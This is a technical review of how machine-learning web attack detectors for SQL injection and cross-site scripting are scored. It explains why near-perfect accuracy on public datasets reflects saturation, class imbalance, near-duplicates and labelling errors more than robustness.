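# Near-perfect detection scores on web attack datasets: saturation, class imbalance and what the scores say about robustness

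## How web attack detectors work and how they are scored

Web attack detection means telling harmful requests to a website apart from ordinary ones. Researchers have tried machine learning on it since at least 2007, and many of the resulting detectors score above 99 percent on public collections of requests. *Adaptive Dual-Layer Web Application Firewall (ADL-WAF) Leveraging Machine Learning* (Sameh and Selim, 2025) reports an accuracy of 99.88 percent, and *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with BERT-GNN for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) reports 99.67 percent. Such a score describes how a detector performed on a particular dataset. Judging whether it would hold up on a live website, or against an attacker who keeps rewriting an attack until it gets through, first requires knowing where the data came from and what the score counts.

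### Requests, payloads and firewalls

A browser loads a page or submits a form by sending the website a request in a format called HTTP. The request specifies an action and an address, usually with headers (details about the browser and the session) and sometimes a body, such as the contents of a form. It often includes text that the user supplied, like a search term or a comment. This text is called the payload, and most payloads are harmless.

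Two attacks dominate the research on detectors, and both exploit careless handling of the payload. In SQL injection, an attacker writes input that the site's database runs as a command, which can expose or destroy data. In cross-site scripting (XSS), the attacker writes input that another user's browser runs as code. *Detecting Cross-Site Scripting Attacks using Machine Learning* (Mereani and Howe, 2018) studies stored XSS, where the website saves the malicious script, for example in a comment, and every later visitor's browser runs it.

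A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests before they reach the application and blocks those it classifies as malicious. For a traditional WAF, security experts write rules that describe patterns typical of attacks, and the firewall blocks requests that match. A widely used example is the filtering program ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set from OWASP, a web security organisation. *A Thirty-Day Dataset of Malicious HTTP Requests Blocked by OWASP ModSecurity* (2025) covers a month of requests that ModSecurity blocked on a live production server. An analyst can read a rule and see why it matched a request. However, *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (Osama, Elebiary and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules often miss disguised attacks and need manual tuning to keep false alarms tolerable, repeatedly so if the application changes often.

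A learned classifier gets its patterns from examples labeled benign or malicious, rather than from rules written by experts. A training program adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. The classifier can learn patterns that no expert thought of, but it can also learn quirks of how the data was collected, and training alone does not separate the two.

Some detectors train only on benign traffic. *X-WAD* (Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2026) trains language models on normal requests and flags a new request when its pieces are, on average, too improbable. Sameh and Selim use a decision tree to pick out unusual requests and a second classifier to judge whether they are threats. The firewall blocks only requests that both flag.

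### The usual study, from payloads to a score

Most studies follow the same recipe, and Musoke and colleagues' is a fairly typical case. They start with a file of 30,919 short texts from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Each text has a label, and 63.2 percent are benign. They convert everything to lower case and trim stray spaces. (Mereani and Howe also remove duplicates at this stage.)

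A classifier works on numbers, so the text must first be converted. The oldest way is to pick features by hand. Mereani and Howe use 59 yes-or-no features, of which 38 record whether a script contains a given punctuation mark or combination of marks, and 21 cover things like particular JavaScript functions.

Word weighting needs less judgement. Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad (2009), in *Classification of HTTP Attacks*, merge all the training requests of one class into a single document, which gives eight documents, one for valid requests and seven for types of attack. They then weight each term by tf-idf, the product of two quantities:

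- tf, the term's share of all the terms in the document
- idf, the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the term

A term that occurs in all eight documents gets log(8/8) = 0 and has no effect. A term that occurs in only one document gets log 8, so it counts heavily toward that class. A new request goes to the class whose weights it matches best, unless it matches the valid class strongly enough to be let through.

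Musoke and colleagues use embeddings, the more recent method. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into 768 numbers that reflect its context. A second network links each token to its neighbours, combines their numbers, averages the result over the query and outputs a score for each class.

Researchers then split the dataset. They use the training set to adjust the classifier and the validation set to make choices along the way, such as when to stop training. The test set should stay untouched until the end because it stands in for new data. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Packet Payload* (2019) divides one common dataset roughly 70/10/20 into these three sets. Musoke and colleagues describe a 70/30 split into training and test data. During training, they give attacks extra weight because there are fewer of them, and they search across 40 combinations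 of settings.

In cross-validation, the researcher splits the training data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad did this and got more than 0.99 on every measure. They then trained the classifier on the whole training set and ran it on a separate test set, which the organisers of a competition had withheld until the competition ended. Accuracy fell to 0.94, and the share of attacks the classifier caught fell to 0.88. A study that only splits one collection can't measure this kind of drop.

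### What the scores count

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 requests, 2,000 of them attacks, and a detector produces these (invented) results:

| | Flagged as attack | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (2,000) | 1,900 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| Benign requests (8,000) | 80 false positives | 7,920 true negatives |

This is a confusion matrix. The ordinary scores are all fractions built from its four cells:

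- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (1,900 + 7,920) / 10,000 = 98.2 percent.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 1,900 / 2,000 = 95 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it wrongly flags: 80 / 8,000 = 1 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks: 1,900 / 1,980 = 96.0 percent.
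- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 95.5 percent here. It takes no account of true negatives.

Recall is calculated only from attacks, and the false positive rate only from benign requests. Precision uses both, so it changes with the share of attacks in the data even when the detector stays the same. Sameh and Selim at one point wrongly describe precision as "the false positive rate". In the example, precision is 96 percent and the false positive rate is 1 percent.

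The cells of a confusion matrix are also easy to mix up, and Mereani and Howe appear to have done so. Their best classifier made 65 errors on a test set of 13,000 malicious and 13,000 benign scripts. They describe these as 15 false positives and 50 missed attacks. But each row of their confusion matrix adds up to 13,000 for all four classifiers they tested, so the rows are almost certainly the true classes, which would make the errors 15 missed attacks and 50 false positives. Accuracy is 99.75 percent either way, but the false positive rate goes from about 0.12 percent to 0.38 percent.

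Musoke and colleagues' numbers are consistent. Thirty percent of their data is about 9,276 queries, and they report 10 false positives and 21 missed attacks. Those 31 errors give an accuracy of 99.67 percent, which matches the figure they report.

All of these scores assume that the detector answers yes or no. Most classifiers actually output a number, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the value above which the detector flags a request. Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad set theirs by cross-validation on the training data, which is the honest way to do it, since a threshold picked on the test set would flatter the result. Here is the invented detector again at three thresholds, with the original one in the middle:

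| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,980 | 400 | 99% | 5% | 83.2% | 95.8% |
| Middle | 1,900 | 80 | 95% | 1% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| High | 1,600 | 8 | 80% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 95.9% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign request. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Connecting the three points above to each other and to the plot's bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.992.

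Of that area, 0.945 lies where the false positive rate is above 5 percent. A firewall running there would block more than one in twenty ordinary requests, which few site owners would accept. The false positive rates that matter in practice cover only a thin strip at the left edge of the curve, which adds little to the total. So the AUC of 1.00 that Musoke and colleagues report after rounding doesn't show how well the detector performs at the very low false positive rates a busy site would need.

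### Where the public datasets come from

Seven public datasets cover most of the ways in which researchers have put such data together.

CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council, generated its 2010 dataset automatically for a Spanish-language shopping application built in-house. A program filled in the application's parameters with values from one database to make normal requests and from another to make anomalous ones, and CSIC used two security testing tools to help generate the attacks. The "anomalous" label also covers innocent mistakes, such as letters in a telephone number, and *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) notes that the proportion of real attacks is unspecified. Reported sizes vary too. The dataset has two files of 36,000 normal requests each and one of 25,065 anomalous requests, but CSIC's description mentions 36,000 normal requests in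 all, and Sameh and Selim's total of 61,000 evidently leaves out one of the normal files.

The ECML/PKDD 2007 set comes from a competition at a European machine-learning conference. The competition's organisers worked from real web traffic with the security company Bee Ware. The call for entries, ECML/PKDD's *Analyzing Web Traffic* (2007), said that 20 percent of requests would be attacks, but Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad counted 30 percent in the training set and 40 percent in the test set. The organisers' report, *Web Analyzing Traffic Challenge* by Raïssi, Brissaud and colleagues, gives the "ratio of attacks" as 70 and 60 percent. These figures match the shares of valid requests in Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad's count, so the report probably mislabels them. Raïssi and colleagues also explain that the attacks look real but could not have succeeded, because their makers built them blindly, without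 the right targets.

HttpParams and the Kaggle set are harder to trace. Sameh and Selim report that HttpParams has 31,067 samples. Musoke and colleagues, describing earlier work, count 10,852 SQL injection attacks and 19,304 normal queries in it. The remaining 911 samples are presumably attacks of other types. Neither paper gives the source of the attack or normal samples. Musoke and colleagues also don't say who collected or labelled the Kaggle queries, although two of the earlier studies they review used a Kaggle set of the same name.

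Mereani and Howe collected their own scripts. The benign scripts came from developer and university sites. The malicious training scripts came from several places, including sites known to be untrustworthy, but the malicious test scripts all came from XSSed, an online archive of websites vulnerable to XSS.

Sureda Riera, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues built the SR-BH 2020 dataset by exposing a WordPress server to the internet for 12 days in July 2020 and recording the requests it received (*SR-BH 2020 multi-label dataset*). ModSecurity, running in detection-only mode, tagged requests without blocking them. The researchers then reviewed the tags, partly by hand, though later work has found attacks among the requests they left as normal. About 65 percent of the labelled attacks are SQL injection, based on class counts from Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin.

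CIC-IDS2017 is a general network dataset with a small set of web attacks. In *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, Sharafaldin, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani imitated the behaviour of 25 users to produce benign traffic and attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice application. The SQL injection ran from 10:40 to 10:42 on one Thursday morning, according to the timetable in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) reports 21 records for SQL injection, 652 for XSS and 1,507 for password guessing.

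Those records are flows, meaning statistical summaries of a connection, such as its duration and packet sizes, with no payload text. Getting the text requires going back to the raw packets, which changes the class ratio. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Packet Payload* has 9,147 anomalous and 20,228 normal samples from the same day, so 31 percent are attacks, compared with 1.3 percent of the morning's flows.

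| Dataset | Size | Benign share | Benign half | Malicious half | Labels | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIC 2010 | 97,065 requests | 74% (59% with one normal file) | Generated for one shopping application | Generated with attack tools; includes harmless errors | Set by the generating program | *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* |
| ECML/PKDD 2007 | 50,116 training, 70,143 test | 70% and 60% | Based on real web traffic | Built blindly, unable to succeed | Expert classification | Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad |
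| HttpParams (2015) | 31,067 samples | 62% | Not stated | Not stated; mostly SQL injection | Not stated | Sameh and Selim; Musoke and colleagues |
| Kaggle SQL injection (in use by 2022) | 30,919 queries | 63.2% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Musoke and colleagues |
| Mereani and Howe XSS (2018) | 4,000 training, 26,000 test | 50% | Developer and university sites | Mixed sources in training; XSSed archive only in test | Apparently by source | Mereani and Howe |
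| SR-BH 2020 | 907,814 requests | 57.9% | Traffic to an exposed server | Traffic to the same server | ModSecurity tags, then review | Mendeley Data |
| CIC-IDS2017, web attack morning | 170,366 flows | 98.7% | Simulated users | Staged attacks on a practice application | By time, address, port and protocol | *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* |

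Much larger datasets have appeared since. The *Rule-Based SQL Injection (RbSQLi) Dataset* (2025) has 10.3 million entries, 27 percent of them malicious, and the *Large-Scale Annotated Dataset for Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) Attack Detection* (2026) has 1.8 million records after deduplication. The older datasets still matter because many published scores come from them.

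## Benchmark saturation: when very different models all score near 100 percent

On several of these older datasets, a decision tree and a large neural network now score within a point of each other, just short of 100 percent. Such datasets are usually called saturated, because they can no longer show which detector is better.

### What saturation is and isn't

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation and applies the definition to 60 tests of language models. A benchmark is saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are tied well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better model may still pull ahead.

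To measure how tight the tie is, they take the best score s1 and the fifth-best score s5, as fractions, and estimate how much the gap between them would vary by chance:

SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / m]

Normally m would be n, the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n because otherwise the few benchmarks with huge test sets would hardly ever count as saturated. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5) / SE. It equals 1 when the first and fifth models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 40 percent would also get a 1, and the index only makes sense alongside the scores themselves.

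People often confuse saturation with a solved task, an overfitted model or a leaked test set.

Web attack detection is solved when detectors work well on live traffic to all sorts of sites, but a saturated benchmark shows only that they do well on one test. Akhtar and colleagues point out, however, that if a benchmark is valid and covers its task properly, models that all score near the maximum may have mastered the task.

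An overfitted detector has learned accidental details of its training examples, so it does noticeably worse on a test set from the same source than on those examples. Musoke and colleagues conclude that their BERT-GNN detector did not overfit, because the loss (a measure of error) stayed low on validation data. That seems right, and the detector's score of 99.67 percent on held-out queries supports it. But a detector that hasn't overfitted can still score this high because the test is easy.

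Leakage is a data-splitting fault in which test examples, or near-duplicates of them, also appear in the training set. It can cause saturation, but benchmarks can also saturate without it. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though this comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. When they modelled all the factors together, a benchmark's age and a small test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

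Readers can recognise a saturated dataset without the index. There is little left to measure if a simple baseline scores almost as high as an elaborate model, the gaps between models are smaller than the sampling error, and the best model makes only a handful of mistakes. Some of those mistakes may come from wrong labels, since a correct prediction on a mislabelled request counts as an error.

### Reported scores from 2009 to 2026

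Web attack detectors were already scoring high more than a decade ago. *Machine Learning for Detection and Mitigation of Web Vulnerabilities and Web Attacks* (Shahid, 2023) reviews XSS detectors from 2009 onward. The first worked with only 62 malicious scripts, and its best precision was 92 percent. By 2012, another group had reached 98 percent accuracy on a much larger collection. For CSIC 2010, *HTTP2vec* (2021) cites a detector by Liu and colleagues that caught over 99 percent of attacks. *Web Application Attack Detection using Deep Learning* (Alma and Das, 2020) reports a perfect ROC result on the ECML/PKDD data. The highest accuracy in the table below is the 99.99 percent on HttpParams claimed in *Enhancing Web Attack Detection Efficiency Based on Natural Language Processing Techniques* (Cho, Nguyen and Mai, 2026).

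| Year | Dataset | Detector | Reported score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | ECML/PKDD 2007 | Word weighting | Above 99% on every measure in cross-validation; 94% accuracy on the withheld test set | Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad |
| 2012 | XSSed attacks, benign pages from DMOZ and ClueWeb09 | Support vector machine | 98% accuracy | Shahid |
| 2018 | XSSed attacks, benign samples from DMOZ | DeepXSS, a recurrent neural network | 99.5% precision, 97.9% recall | Shahid |
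| 2019 | 138,569 records, attacks from XSSed | MLPXSS, a simple neural network | 99.32% accuracy | Shahid |
| 2020 | ECML/PKDD 2007 | Autoencoder | ROC value of 1 | Alma and Das |
| By 2021 | CSIC 2010 | Supervised detector by Liu and colleagues | 99.12% recall, 0.22% false positive rate | *HTTP2vec* |
| 2022 | Kaggle SQL injection | Naive Bayes | 98.33% accuracy | Musoke and colleagues |
| 2025 | SR-BH 2020 | XGBoost | 99.25% accuracy | Osama and colleagues |
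| 2026 | HttpParams | Small language model plus neural network | 99.99% accuracy | Cho and colleagues |
| 2026 | Kaggle SQL injection | Support vector machine on embeddings | 99.82% accuracy | Musoke and colleagues |

The rows use different measures and test sets, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. *HTTP2vec* warns that Liu and colleagues' test set was smaller and more unbalanced than its own, which may have inflated their recall.

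Cho and colleagues report 99.99 percent for all metrics in their abstract, but their results table lists a precision of 99.95 percent and a recall of 99.85 percent. Attacks make up 37.9 percent of the dataset, so missed attacks come to about 0.057 percent of all payloads and false alarms to about 0.019 percent, which implies an accuracy of roughly 99.92 percent. The test set was also too small to produce an accuracy of 99.99 percent. It held 10 percent of the 31,067 payloads, or about 3,107, so a single mistake would lower accuracy from 100 percent to 99.97 percent.

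The correction makes little difference because earlier models already scored close to 100 percent. In the same results table, an earlier decision tree scores 99.68 percent, which would be about ten mistakes on 3,107 payloads.

### The Kaggle queries

The Kaggle SQL injection set shows saturation most clearly, because one group has run many different models on it. In *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, Musoke, Badii and Ashlam (August 2026) trained seven standard classifiers on tf-idf word frequencies and, separately, on embeddings from DistilBERT, a smaller and faster relative of BERT. They then built a stacked ensemble, in which a small neural network combines the attack probabilities estimated by the three best embedding classifiers.

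| Classifier | Accuracy on word frequencies | Accuracy on DistilBERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.12% | 89.76% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.33% | 99.56% |
| Logistic regression | 98.82% | 99.76% |
| Support vector machine | 99.05% | 99.82% |
| Decision tree | 99.18% | 97.99% |
| XGBoost | 99.39% | 99.74% |
| Random forest | 99.47% | 99.45% |
| Stacked ensemble | – | 99.81% |

Every word-frequency baseline scores between 98.1 and 99.5 percent. Three of the seven classifiers do better on word frequencies than on embeddings, including the random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Among the highest-scoring models, the ensemble misclassifies 12 of the 6,184 test queries, with 6 missed attacks and 6 false alarms. The support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes, has an accuracy that corresponds to 11 errors. A significance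 test found no difference between the two models.

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, as Musoke and colleagues acknowledge. They tuned most of the embedding classifiers but left the baselines at their default settings. For the baselines, they also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which makes artificial attacks by blending real ones, and measured performance by cross-validation. They describe applying SMOTE before cross-validation. If they did it in that order, some test examples were blends of training examples, which would inflate the baselines' scores.

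The top five detectors score between 99.56 percent (gradient boosting) and 99.82 percent, which gives a saturation index of 0.92, or "very high", on Akhtar and colleagues' measure. But the measure uses √n, which treats the 6,184 queries as if there were only 79. With the full 6,184, the index falls to about 0.001, because the gap between gradient boosting's 27 errors and the best detector's 11 is larger than sampling error would explain. The top four, with 11, 12, 15 and 16 errors, are still within sampling error of one another. The data are therefore enough to identify a slightly worse model, but not to rank the best ones.

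The ensemble scored 99.81 percent, compared with 99.47 percent for the random forest on word frequencies. That is a difference of 21 queries on this test set, all from the same file as the training data. The ensemble still made almost two thirds fewer errors, and a reduction that large would matter a lot on a site with millions of requests a day.

With accuracy tied, Musoke and colleagues recommend the ensemble for its speed. They report that it takes 0.0136 seconds on the whole test set, against 1.896 seconds for the support vector machine. But the ensemble needs the output of three classifiers, one of which is the support vector machine, so 0.0136 seconds can't be its full running time and evidently covers only the final step.

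Musoke and colleagues' BERT-GNN paper uses a different split of the same data and includes a more direct check. To measure how much the network linking neighbouring tokens contributed, they removed it and fed BERT's summary of each query to a logistic regression, a very simple classifier. Accuracy fell from 99.67 to 99.66 percent, a difference of one error. A small neural network in place of the logistic regression scored 99.73 percent. They also tested the full detector with altered links. It scored 99.65 percent with all the links deleted and 99.59 percent with random links.

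They conclude that the accuracy comes from BERT and that the links add nothing meaningful on this "near-saturated benchmark". In their other paper, a random forest on word frequencies reaches 99.47 percent without a language model, so even BERT probably adds only a fraction of a percentage point.

### Detectors written by language models

An even simpler kind of detector is a short program with fixed rules. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Security Attack Detectors Generated by LLMs*, Pasini, Kim and colleagues (2024) had language models write such programs. Each prompt asked for a Python function that returns true if a piece of text contains an attack. Some prompts also included a few labelled examples, extracts from a public reference page on attacks, or both. Pasini and colleagues ran every prompt 40 times, used a labelled validation set to choose the best settings and functions,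 and scored those on separate test data.

They report F2, which combines precision p and recall r as 5pr / (4p + r) and so gives recall more weight. Both test sets are balanced.

| Attack | Test examples | Best written function | Trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7,946 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| XSS | 5,291 | 0.965 | 0.998 and 0.995 |

On the SQL injection data, a readable function with no trained parameters does practically as well as SOFIA, a detector developed for that dataset, so the difference between the two classes must be simple enough to write down. The XSS data, from Mereani's public repository, isn't quite as easy. Pasini and colleagues call their functions comparable to the trained detectors on both tasks. That is generous for XSS, where the best function falls 0.035 short of a perfect score and the best neural network falls 0.002 short. The language models that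 wrote the functions date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones might well write better functions.

Most of the functions scored much lower than the best ones. A plain prompt, with no examples or reference material, gave scores 34 points lower for XSS and 18 points lower for SQL injection. Picking the best functions also took thousands of labelled examples, even though nobody trained a model on them. So the experiment shows that good simple rules exist for this data, but not that any sensible rule is good enough.

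### Lower scores on the same data

Some methods score well below 100 percent on the Kaggle set. According to Musoke and colleagues' review of earlier work, *SQL Injection Detection Using RNN Deep Learning Model* (ALAzzawi, 2023) reached only 90.12 percent with one recurrent neural network and 84.89 percent with another. Both networks beat the 63.2 percent that a detector would get by calling every query benign, but they did far worse than a model that only counts words.

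The cause is probably the method. Recurrent networks read text in order, but ALAzzawi's data preparation included word counts and tf-idf, which discard that order. Musoke and colleagues' results include a similar case, in which Naive Bayes scores 98.12 percent on word frequencies and 89.76 percent on embeddings of the same queries. Naive Bayes treats each feature as independent evidence, but the 768 numbers in an embedding overlap heavily, so it counts the same evidence many times.

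Other datasets show the same kind of spread, so scores on saturated data can still reveal when a method suits its inputs poorly. On HttpParams, Cho and colleagues list a support vector machine with an older type of embedding at 91.40 percent. Shahid describes a 2020 study of 240,000 scripts in which a decision tree reached 98.81 percent and naive Bayes only 65.27. *HTTP2vec* reports an F1 of 84.12 percent on part of CSIC 2010 for a detector trained without labels.

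Models with similar accuracy can differ widely on another measure. Osama and colleagues trained four models to name the type of attack in SR-BH 2020 requests. Their accuracies were close, from 97.12 to 99.25 percent, but their macro-averaged F1 scores, which give rare attack types as much weight as common ones, ranged from 75.22 to 96.77 percent. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, came first on both measures, ahead of three neural networks that were slower to train.

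Changing the data also leaves more room to tell detectors apart. When Osama and colleagues added noisy, tool-generated attack traffic and more varied benign requests, XGBoost fell to 95.09 percent and the neural networks to between 85 and 87 percent. *Multi-Agent Honeypot-Based Request-Response Context Dataset for Improved SQL Injection Detection Performance* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 140,973 labelled pairs, each containing a request and the database's response. On some tasks, training two kinds of neural network on these pairs improved accuracy by over 40 percent compared with payload-only versions.

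### Attack syntax or dataset quirks?

The best defence of the high scores is that injection attacks look different from ordinary text. An SQL injection has to contain some SQL syntax where a name or search term should be, and an XSS attack has to contain something that a browser will run. Customers seldom type either. On this view, a word-counting model that scores 98 percent has learned the true difference between the classes, and there is little more to learn.

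Pasini and colleagues' SQL injection result supports this. A language model writing a function draws mainly on general knowledge of attacks, so the function has little chance of being fitted to the quirks of one dataset. The winning settings used only two labelled examples. Choosing the winner on the validation set could still have introduced some quirks, but probably not enough to explain a score of 0.991.

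The high scores may instead come from classifiers learning accidental patterns in how the data was assembled, and there are signs of this too. In the Kaggle set, the number of words in a query has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, because the attacks tend to be longer. Length isn't what makes an attack work, and many harmless comments are long. The attacks that BERT-GNN missed were mostly short, as one would expect if it relied partly on length, although short queries also give any detector less information. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* notes that some request fields in CSIC 2010 only ever take a limited set of values. The requests are all for a single shop, so a detector can do well by learning what is normal for that shop.

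Both explanations may be partly true, and a random split can't distinguish them because any quirk of the dataset appears in both the training and test sets. A better check is to train on one dataset and test on another with the same kind of attack from a different source. Accuracy should mostly carry over if the detector has learned SQL grammar, but drop sharply if it has learned the quirks of one file. Musoke and colleagues recommend this kind of test for future work, along with real firewall traffic.

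Another option is to leave whole types of attack out of training. In the related field of detecting text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0 percent accuracy on a random split and 75.5 percent when most test attacks belonged to three types missing from training. This is a harsh test, since a detector could catch every SQL injection and still miss XSS. A fairer test of a SQL injection detector would withhold only some varieties of SQL injection.

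*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. They scored above 98 percent on data similar to their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 points on data from other sources. The paper attributes the drop to the classifiers learning superficial patterns. Web attack detectors may well lose less, because harmful prompts, unlike web attacks, have no fixed grammar.

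The benign data needs testing as well. A programming forum gets harmless posts full of SQL. A detector that only looks for SQL words would flag them, while one that has learned how an injection differs from ordinary SQL should let most of them through. An even easier check for the Kaggle set is to train a classifier on word count alone and see how far above 63.2 percent it scores, then retest the full detectors on attacks and benign queries of matching length.

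## Duplicates, wrong labels and narrow data: why a dataset can be easier than live traffic

Four faults in particular can make a dataset easier than live traffic: near-duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets, wrong labels, benign and malicious examples from different sources, and attacks that come from a few tools or target a single site. Each can raise a detector's score without improving the detector.

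### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

A near-duplicate differs from another example only in details irrelevant to the task, such as a session number. An attack tool may send one payload to a hundred addresses, and researchers sometimes merge files that overlap. A random split can then put copies of the same payload in both the training and test sets. If a test payload has one other copy in the dataset, an 80/20 split gives that copy an 80 percent chance of being in the training set. With four other copies, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. The detector can then classify the test payload correctly just by memorizing a copy's label.

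Suppose 90 percent of test requests have a duplicate in the training set. A detector that classifies all of those correctly, but only 90 percent of the new requests, has an accuracy of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99 percent.

Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, measured this effect on a different task, detecting secrets such as passwords that programmers left in source code on GitHub. The benchmark has 97,479 samples, each consisting of the 200 characters before and after a possible secret. Of these samples, 69.3 percent were exact copies of at least one other sample and 8.7 percent were near-duplicates.

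Jaccard similarity is the number of items two samples share divided by the number that appear in either. Two samples counted as near-duplicates if their names and literal values had a similarity both above 0.8 when compared as sets and above 0.7 when repeated items were counted separately.

They then tested four models on 23,352 of the samples under three conditions, and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

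MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

T and F stand for true and false, and P and N for positives and negatives. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

| Model | All duplicates kept | Exact duplicates removed | Tested only on unique samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen, with a small network on top | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
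| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest missed 14 percent of secrets in the first condition and 44 percent in the last. The duplicates also hid differences between models, since the gap between the best and worst grew from 0.08 to 0.25.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Removing exact duplicates more than halved the dataset, so the models had less to learn from, and code that resembles nothing else in the benchmark may be harder to classify even without leakage. But all four models show large drops.

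Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found an even bigger effect in a program that repairs security flaws in code. Its dataset merged two overlapping collections, and 796 samples appeared in both the training and test sets. The program's reported accuracy of 44 percent fell to an average of 9 percent when they removed these duplicates from the training data, and 13 percent when they removed them from the test set instead. Memorization helps more with writing a repair than with making a yes-or-no decision, so a web attack detector would probably lose less accuracy.

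SR-BH 2020, the 12 days of requests to an exposed WordPress server, may contain a lot of repetition. Osama and colleagues cleaned it with MinHash, which gives each request a short fingerprint, and locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar fingerprints so that a program needn't compare every pair. They report removing about 519,000 near-duplicate benign payloads. The benign class has 525,195 requests, so only about 6,000 would be left.

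The figure of 519,000 duplicates is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Osama and colleagues also relabelled 48,522 benign requests as malicious, which brings the total to 567,522, more than the benign class contained. At least 42,000 requests would have to be in both groups. Yet the paper's class counts for the cleaned data still list 525,195 normal requests. Training times don't settle the matter, because one model's fell from 39 hours to four and a half while another's barely changed. Heavy repetition is plausible on a single test site, but the 519,000 figure isn't reliable enough to show how much there was.

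The accuracy of XGBoost, the study's best model, barely changed after the cleaning, falling from 99.25 to 99.01 percent. Duplicates could still have inflated the score, because the hashing step targeted only benign requests and left in about 250,000 SQL injection requests, including any near-copies.

Some repetition is realistic because bots send the same request over and over, and a site owner might reasonably want a score that reflects this. But that score is weak evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, so a study should also report a score for those. Researchers can get one by grouping near-duplicates before splitting the data and keeping each group on one side of the split.

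### Labels that repeat a firewall's mistakes

Random labelling mistakes usually lower a score because nothing in a request predicts them, but mistakes that follow a rule can raise it. ModSecurity assigned the initial labels in SR-BH, so an attack that its rules missed went into the dataset as benign unless the later review caught it. A detector trained on these labels can learn to miss the same attacks, and those misses will count as correct because the test labels contain the same errors.

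Osama and colleagues checked the benign labels in three steps. First, a script with 127 text patterns flagged about 10 percent of the benign class. They then ran Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight language model, on all 525,195 requests labelled benign, and it classified 48,522 (9.2 percent) as malicious. Finally, specialists in web penetration testing reviewed more than 300 randomly selected requests and agreed with the model's classification every time.

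If the model was right, 5.3 percent of SR-BH's 907,814 labels are wrong, which limits what a high score can show about a detector's accuracy. Let a be the share of requests on which a detector agrees with the labels, and e the share of labels that are wrong. The detector's true accuracy is (1 − e) + (1 − a) in the best case, where every disagreement falls on a wrong label, and a − e in the worst case, where every disagreement falls on a correct one.

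XGBoost agreed with the original labels on 99.25 percent of test requests. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the whole dataset, XGBoost's true accuracy was between 93.9 and 95.4 percent, and it reproduced at least 86 percent of the labelling errors, because its few disagreements with the labels could account for at most 14 percent of them. A detector that matched every original label would score 100 percent but miss 11 percent of the attacks.

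After the relabelling, XGBoost's predictions matched the new labels 99.01 percent of the time. Because the model can match either set of labels this well, its score doesn't show which set is right.

The new labels have limits too. The language model was used only on the benign class, so it could not correct harmless requests labelled as attacks. Agreement on all 300 reviewed requests is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1 percent, or some 5,000 requests. Osama and colleagues don't say how many of the 300 the model had relabelled. A random sample of 300 from the benign class would include only about 28 relabelled requests, too few to rule out a 10 percent error rate among all relabelled requests. Osama and colleagues also don't say whether the reviewers knew the model's labels beforehand.

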